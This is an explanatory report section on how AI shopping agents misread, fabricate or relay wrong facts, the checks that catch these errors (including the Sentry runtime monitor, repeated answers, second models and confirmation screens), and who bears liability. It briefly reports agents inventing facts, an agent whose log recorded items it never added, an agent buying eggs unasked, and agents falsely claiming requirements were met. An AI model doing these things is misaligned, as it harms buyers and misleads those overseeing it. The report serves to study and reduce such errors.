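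*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar problem in 265,000 answers to science and maths questions. For 77% of the science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong for 48% of those questions. An exploratory check on newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, showed the same overconfidence. Ding suggests that later training may concentrate a model on one answer without making that answer more accurate, but the study doesn't establish the cause. These were difficult multiple-choice questions, so a shopper shouldn't expect such a high error rate.

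*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA3-8B gave the same answer all ten times for about 12% of its fabrications on one test. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers when they are unsure, which makes fabrications easier to detect. Developers can use this method only with models that allow further training.

One fabrication can also make the next harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined false claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was about 30% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first in a run, and there were nearly four times as many later claims as first ones. So if an agent invents a deposit and then invents refund terms, the refund terms may look more certain than the deposit.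 Asking about each fact in a new conversation seems a sensible precaution.

*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that even when the answers disagree, the disagreement doesn't reveal the cause. The agent should check the page again rather than accept the most common answer.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not have learned the same mistake. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating a wrong answer, and found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

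*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong.

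The question format explains some of the difference. Multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options. Tan and colleagues used open questions and counted only errors that both models repeated consistently. Questions about deposits and deadlines are open, but they also have a few common wrong answers, such as a round sum or last year's figure.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

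both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models check the same claims and each accepts 10% of the false ones. If their errors are unrelated, both models accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the level researchers found in models' text answers, this rises to 3.25%. The second model still helps, but the pair misses about three times as many false claims as it would if the errors were unrelated.

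In tests of 15 open models in pairs, 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false in the worst case. The tests matched true claims with false ones, so they contained far more errors than a normal product page. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them but hardly changed how often both were wrong.

Gorbett and colleagues also used opposite statements to catch errors. A model that accepts both "the deposit is more than £200" and "the deposit is £200 or less" must be wrong about one of them, and a program can detect this without knowing the deposit. In their tests of text answers, such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, so it did not contradict itself.

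### Looking up interactions and catchments

An agent has to use a clinical database to check whether two medicines interact, and the school authority's own map to check which side of a school boundary a house is on, because a numerical range can't settle either question. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends drawing medical answers from approved sources, partly because a system can then decline to answer when the sources contain nothing relevant.

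To check a medicine for interactions, the agent identifies the active ingredients, looks up every pair and shows the buyer the database's own wording and severity grade. It can easily miss an ingredient. For example, many cold remedies combine paracetamol with a decongestant, and an agent that looks up only the paracetamol will miss any warning about the decongestant. The agent also needs to ask what else the person takes.

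If the database has no entry for a pair of medicines, the agent should report only that it found no entry. The pair may be safe, nobody may have assessed it, or the agent may have misspelled a name. A lookup should reveal that a medicine such as "dimicillin" is invented, unless the search tool substitutes the closest real name.

To check a school's catchment area, the agent should use the map for the child's year of entry, although even the official map may not yet show a boundary change. For schools that rank children by distance, the agent can look up only the cut-off distances from past years.

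The model can also misreport a record it has found. To prevent this, a program can show the buyer the original database entry or map result, with its date, instead of letting the model rephrase it.

### Recovering from mistakes during the task

The checks so far test individual facts. An agent can also make mistakes in its actions, such as repeating a search that finds nothing or choosing a size it never verified. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches for such failures while the agent works.

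Sentry checks each action together with the agent's five most recent steps. If the shop's software can't execute an action, Sentry prompts the agent to rewrite it. If the agent is stuck or relies on something it hasn't observed, Sentry gives it an explanation of the problem and up to five lessons from earlier recoveries. Sentry then monitors up to ten more steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

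In WebShop, a simulated shop, Sentry raised the average score of an agent running on the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 0.170 to 0.468. A perfect purchase scores 1, and a partly suitable one gets partial credit. Across four benchmarks, which also covered programming and other online tasks, Sentry resolved 81.7% of the 939 failures it detected. It resolved 92.6% of invalid actions but 70.2% of failures of reasoning or grounding, the category that includes fabrication.

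Sentry made most of those judgements itself, so a comparison with unaided agents is more informative. Ji and colleagues took 200 points where Sentry had offered advice and continued each task from there with and without the advice. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without it. Its final score was higher with the advice in 74 cases, lower in 25 and the same in 101.

When Sentry intervened without first checking whether the agent needed help, the agent's WebShop score fell to 0.136, below its score without help.

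A better score also doesn't make the purchases safe. With Sentry, 79 of the 100 WebShop tasks ended in a purchase, but only 14 were fully correct. One saved lesson for an agent running out of steps is to "prioritize committing over further exploration". That makes sense in a test that gives partial credit for an imperfect purchase and none for buying nothing, but many real buyers would rather buy nothing than make an imperfect purchase.

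Sentry also used the same model to act, detect failures and judge recoveries, so the model could miss its own mistakes. Ji and colleagues found similar gains with the larger GPT-OSS-120B but did not test the leading commercial models.

### Comparing the page, the feed and the checkout

Before paying, the agent can compare the price on the page with the price in the shop's data feed and the total at checkout. If the page gives £2,030 and the feed gives 203000, the feed probably uses pence. For two travellers at £2,030 each, the agent should expect a total of £4,060. If the checkout total is £4,460, the unexplained £400 could be port taxes or insurance that the site added by default.

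The agent should account for every pound of the difference. A rule that tolerates a 10% discrepancy would let the whole £400 through unexplained.

This comparison catches many misread and outdated prices because the checkout determines what the buyer pays. It can't catch an error in the shop's price database, since all three figures may come from there. The agent also has to compare the sailing date, cabin and cancellation terms separately, because a matching total doesn't confirm them.

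The assistant should take the order details from the shop's basket rather than from its own log. In a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one agent's log recorded that three items had been added to a food order. Only two had been added to the basket, but the participant believed the log.

The agent should also use the same location from search to checkout. Šteimantas describes a shopping agent that found products in stock but then couldn't buy them. It had searched without specifying a location, and shops vary their stock by where the customer is.

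In Britain, the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication* requires that, when a payment needs extra proof of identity, the payer be told the amount and the payee and the approval code be specific to both. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the EU text of the rule, also requires the code to match the original amount, so a seller can't reuse it for a larger sum. But the rule doesn't cover what the buyer is getting, so someone could properly approve £4,060 for a cruise in the wrong week.

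### What the buyer needs to see

The last check is to ask the buyer. According to the law firm Ashurst, Britain's competition regulator lists mandatory confirmation of high-risk actions among its safeguards for AI agents. For a purchase, a useful confirmation screen would show:

- the buyer's original request, word for word
- the exact product, seller, dates and quantity
- the full amount, its currency and what it covers
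- the cancellation and renewal terms, quoted from the seller's page
- anything the agent assumed or couldn't find, and any check that failed

More informative screens seem to help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 80 volunteers. They approved 55.0% of requests that broke the user's instructions when they saw a short description, but 24.2% when they saw the instructions, the exact action and its overall effect.

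People who check an agent's work still miss many of its errors. When the agent in the aquarium task estimated the youth price, only three of the six participants noticed, and none of the three worked out the correct answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tested three ways of presenting an agent's finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Several accepted wrong answers because the agent's process looked reasonable.

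The researchers built a new screen around the list of requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, from 73% to 77%. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 on the old screen. The new screen showed a green tick whenever the agent reported that it had met a requirement, even if it hadn't, which may have reassured them. A safer design would show ticks only for results that a separate program has verified.

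Each of these studies had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The participants knew their task was to look for errors, so shoppers in a hurry might well do worse.

Asking users for approval too often also weakens the check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling computer files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request for approval didn't explain what the action would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software professionals, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust. An agent that learns from past approvals could therefore mistake a tired user's approvals for trust and ask less often.

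Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted some checks during a task as well as at the end, but one remarked that having to check every step would defeat the purpose. For most purchases, one confirmation before payment is probably enough, but the agent should ask the user earlier if a check fails. For example, if someone asks for a cruise in June and none is available, the agent should say so before it spends ten minutes filling in a booking for July.

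The table shows how the checks perform against each kind of error.

| Check | Misreading | Fabrication | Relayed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page content | Doesn't detect it | Prevents some by rejecting blocked or empty pages | Misses it if the page looks normal |
| Source quotation | Catches altered numbers, but not a price from the wrong product | Catches facts with no supporting text | Misses it |
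| Range check | Catches very large errors | Catches only implausible numbers | Catches only implausible numbers |
| Repeated answers | Catches it if the readings vary | Catches it if the answers vary | Misses it |
| Second model | Catches it if the second model reads the page correctly | Catches it unless both models make the same error | Misses it if both use the same source |
| Authoritative lookup | Catches values that conflict with the record | Catches claims that conflict with the record | Catches it if the record is correct and current |
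| Monitoring during the task | Catches some errors that conflict with the page | Catches some unsupported claims | Misses it unless another page contradicts the source |
| Page, feed and checkout | Catches most wrong prices | Catches invented prices, but not invented terms | Catches outdated prices unless the checkout is wrong too |
| Buyer's confirmation | Depends on the details shown and the buyer's attention | Often fails if the invention is plausible | Works mainly if the buyer already knows the correct fact |

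## Finding and correcting errors after payment

Some errors get past every check, and the buyer then has to notice them. A wrong delivery is the easiest to spot because the buyer sees the goods, such as 72 unwanted eggs. A card statement normally shows the seller, the date and the total, so it can reveal an unexpected charge but not a cruise booked for the wrong week. A mistake about cancellation terms may stay hidden until the traveller cancels, and one about a school catchment may not surface until the council refuses a place. The company responsible may learn of an error only from a complaint or, as with the LJ Hooker listing, from a journalist.

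### Working out what went wrong

Suppose an agent reports that a cruise deposit is refundable. The traveller cancels 30 days before departure, and the cruise line keeps the money. To find the cause, an investigator needs the page the agent received and the text its software passed to the model.

| Page the agent received | Text passed to the model | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Refundable until 60 days before departure" | The same | Misreading: the model dropped the condition |
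| "Refundable until 60 days before departure" | "Refundable" | The software lost the condition |
| Nothing about refunds | Nothing about refunds | Probably a fabrication |
| "Refundable at any time", which is out of date | The same | Relayed error |

Opening the page again after the dispute starts may not help, because the cruise line could have changed it. The agent has to save a dated copy when it first reads the page, along with the user's instructions and its search results. If the claim about refunds appears in none of these, the model either invented it or recalled it from training, and the records can't show which. The agent's own explanation can't replace these records, as Smith found when he asked about his eggs.

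Shoppers rarely have such records, so they depend on the company that runs the agent. Morgan Lewis advises companies to decide before launch whether they will keep chat records, confirmations and transaction logs for disputes. Kiplinger advises buyers to dispute a charge in writing and to take screenshots of every transaction, though a screenshot can prove only what the agent told the buyer, not where the agent got the information.

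### What Google's payment protocol records

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for proving that a buyer authorised an agent's purchase. Its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed digital documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy a particular order, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that order. The shop signs a record of the order, and a code ties both mandates to that record. The code would no longer match if anyone changed the record. Signed receipts record whether the shop and the payment processor accepted the mandates.

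If the buyer is present, they approve the final order on a screen run by ordinary code rather than a language model. Otherwise they approve limits in advance, and the agent signs the final order itself. The shop and the payment companies must check that the order is within those limits.

This check would stop an agent that misread an over-budget cruise's price as a low one, because the cruise line's signed order gives the real price. But if the agent rejected the best offer because it misread the fare as too high, its next choice could still pass the check. The records would then prove that the traveller authorised the purchase, but they would not show the better offer.

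AP2 doesn't record the pages an agent read before assembling an order, so nobody can tell from its records whether the agent misread a page or made something up. The agent also drafts the mandates, and the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out what the buyer wants. A traveller who asks for Naples, meaning the Italian city, and overlooks the word "Florida" on the approval screen has authorised the wrong hotel. The specification also leaves open how companies should settle disputes, how long they should keep the records and how to retrieve them.

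Even a simple dispute can be hard to settle without a shared record. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel imagines an agent that orders a shirt after being told to find one but not buy it. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three sets of records can be accurate without linking the charge to the task. The agent might have used a login permission the user granted weeks earlier.

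AP2 should help in a case like this, because a shop that follows it can't complete the order without a mandate. In July, US senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the different companies' systems.

### What banks and card companies refund

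In Britain, a payment counts as authorised if the customer consented to it in the way they agreed with their bank, usually with a PIN or a fingerprint. Coyle explains that this normally holds even if an AI system chose the goods and filled the basket (*When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing*, Oxford University law blog, February 2026). A customer who approves the payment is usually bound by it.

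If a payment was unauthorised, the bank must refund it unless it can show fraud or gross negligence by the customer. It must generally also refund a payment if it failed to apply a required identity check. A British customer whose agent bought eggs without asking, as Operator did for Fowler, might therefore have grounds for a refund. But Coyle cites a decision by the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against banks, as showing that giving someone unrestricted access to a card and PIN can mean that the payments they make are authorised. A bank could argue that letting an agent use a saved card is similar.

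The payment method also affects how easily a customer can recover money. When a customer disputes a credit-card charge, the card company commonly suspends or reverses the charge while it investigates. With a bank transfer or most debit-card payments, the money has already left the customer's account, and the customer has to try to get it back. The credit card's advantage may be only temporary, since a seller that delivered exactly what the agent ordered has a strong defence.

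The customer could also complain to the company behind the agent. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act, the usual remedies for a badly performed service are to perform it again or reduce its price. Coyle considers these remedies often inadequate for expensive or irreversible purchases. A discount on a £20 subscription would cover very little of a lost £2,030 fare.

In April, Fortune (2026) reported that American Express had announced protection for mistaken purchases by registered AI agents. In November, Kiplinger called American Express the only credit-card provider offering this protection, but the company's *The next generation of commerce* describes it as a future service.

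The published terms apply to US credit cards. The agent has to send American Express a record of what the customer asked for, and the purchase has to differ from that request. Before claiming, the customer must try to return the purchase if possible. The protection covers the full price and other reasonable costs, but claims may fail if the request was subjective, such as asking for the "best" hotel. A nonrefundable room would probably qualify if the customer had specified a refundable one. Overpaying by £370 because the agent misread the listing for a cheaper cruise probably wouldn't qualify, since the cruise it booked still fitted the request.

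### Why the new EU rules don't cover a misread price

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm their defective products cause, even if the manufacturers were not at fault, and it counts software and AI systems as products. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) lists psychological harm, property damage and data loss among the types of damage covered. Coyle notes that the directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as money lost through a payment error.

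Whether someone has a claim under the directive therefore depends more on the consequences of an error than on its type. If an agent fails to warn someone on warfarin about ibuprofen and they suffer a serious bleed, they might have a claim. A traveller who only overpays because the agent misread a fare would have to rely on other law.

An injured customer would also find it easier to prove a claim. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, which might include an agent's logs. They can also presume that a product was defective if it caused damage through an "obvious malfunction" in normal use, or if a likely defect is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons.

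EU countries must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

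The new rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so they may not cover an assistant released earlier. Britain has no equivalent rules, and its strict product liability is largely limited to physical goods.

### When the assistant belongs to the seller

Businesses have a hard time disowning what their assistants tell customers. The best-known early case is Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada over a bereavement fare. According to the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

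Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the deadline, but Air Canada refused. It argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site over another.

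With the discount, the flights would have cost C$979.48. The tribunal awarded Moffatt the difference between that and what he had paid, C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't establish whether the chatbot misread the policy or made one up. The tribunal didn't need to settle that question to decide the case. The ruling is a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts.

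Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. The guidance makes a business responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

A German case went further because it involved a search engine's assistant rather than a seller's. In LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ruled in May on Google's AI Overviews. Two related publishers had complained that searches for one company's name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary accusing them of dishonest practices. The summary also linked them to businesses they had no connection with.

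The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they used its wording and structure and included claims that none of the linked pages made. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court held that this didn't excuse a false statement. It also found that Google could have compared the summaries with their sources. The court banned Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The publishers had sought a ban, not damages, and a shopper misled by a summary would need a different legal claim. According to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026), Google said in June that it planned to appeal.

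Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided a trademark case in Google's favour. According to *KI Flash* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm SKW Schwarz, Google's summaries named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes but largely kept to what the search results said. The court saw the summaries as a way of presenting search results, not as Google's own advertising. The cases involved different areas of law, but they suggest that a company faces more legal risk when its assistant fabricates a claim than when it accurately repeats someone else's.

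### When the assistant belongs to the buyer

Moffatt's argument doesn't work against a seller that displayed the correct price. If a traveller's own agent misreads the fare, the cruise line has made no false statement. The traveller might have a claim against the agent's maker, but there is no known ruling on such a case.

Responsibility for a booking error could be hard to assign, according to Morgan Lewis. A booking assistant might act for the traveller, the booking platform, the hotel or some combination of them, and a clause calling it a mere tool may not settle whom it acts for. The maker's terms may also tell users to check every booking, but that warning is less convincing if the company advertises the assistant as hands-free.

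The closest example to a misread fare in the CMA's guidance is a comparison service whose agent looks for the cheapest deals. The agent's results should be accurate and match the customer's criteria, and the service should disclose how much of the market it searched. A service that kept returning the wrong deals could therefore break consumer law. But the guidance doesn't explain when a single misread fare would entitle a customer to compensation.

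Sellers often reserve the right to undo their own pricing mistakes. In May 2026, after planned maintenance on its website, Carnival Cruise Line briefly offered some cruises far too cheaply. McGreal (2026) reports in *Major cruise company cancels rock-bottom fares after massive website pricing glitch* that one passenger booked a balcony cabin for six days at $300. Trips of about that length typically cost $600 to $1,500 per person.

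Carnival cancelled the bookings, refunded the fares and offered $100 of onboard credit to customers who rebooked by the end of August. If it advertises a wrong price by mistake, its ticket contract lets it either ask for the correct fare or cancel with a full refund. Some customers thought it should have honoured the bookings, and at least one had already booked flights. Others argued that the fares were obviously too good to be true.

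An agent that booked one of those cabins would have read the price correctly, so this would have been a relayed error. The buyer would have got the fare back, but an agent can also book nonrefundable flights within seconds, before the cruise line notices its mistake.

A buyer whose agent misreads a correct price has no such clause to rely on, because Carnival wrote the contract and the traveller can only accept it. In English law, a buyer's mistake about the price doesn't normally undo a contract unless the seller knew or should have known about it. A cruise line that receives an ordinary booking at its normal fare has no reason to suspect one.

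British shoppers can usually cancel an online order for goods within 14 days of delivery for any reason, so they can return an unwanted television. This right doesn't cover fresh food or a cruise on fixed dates, where the buyer depends on the seller's cancellation terms or goodwill. An agent that chose refundable fares by default would give the traveller some of the protection that Carnival gives itself.

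### Who should pay

The case for making users pay for an agent's errors is that they choose to delegate, set the limits and often approve the order. If they could blame the agent for any purchase they regretted, sellers and banks would face many claims they couldn't disprove. But users can't inspect how an agent reads a page, and people who review an agent's work miss many of its errors.

The agent's maker can do more to prevent mistakes because it chooses the model, writes the number-handling code, decides which checks to run and holds most of the records. Coyle warns that under current law, users and payment companies may bear the losses instead of those who design and deploy these systems. Holding the maker liable would give it a reason to add a range check or save the original page. The objection is that the maker can't control a vague request or a wrong price on someone else's website.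 If it were liable for every bad booking, it might also refuse expensive purchases or charge much more for the service.

Merchants should pay when the error is theirs, such as an outdated price or a fee that appears only after payment. Making them pay for an agent's misreading is harder to justify when they showed the right price and supplied what the agent ordered. They could also respond by blocking agents, as United Airlines already has.

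The maker of an AI agent is most clearly responsible when the agent breaks a limit the buyer set in advance, because anyone can compare the order with the limit without guessing what the buyer wanted. American Express plans to use a very similar test, but it would cover the loss itself.

Deciding who should bear a loss is harder when several parties contributed to it. If an agent booking a cruise overlooks taxes added at checkout and the traveller approves the total without reading it, the cruise line, the agent's maker and the traveller could each have prevented the mistake. A signed record of the order would prove that the traveller approved the final price, but it would not include the lower price that led the agent to choose that cruise.
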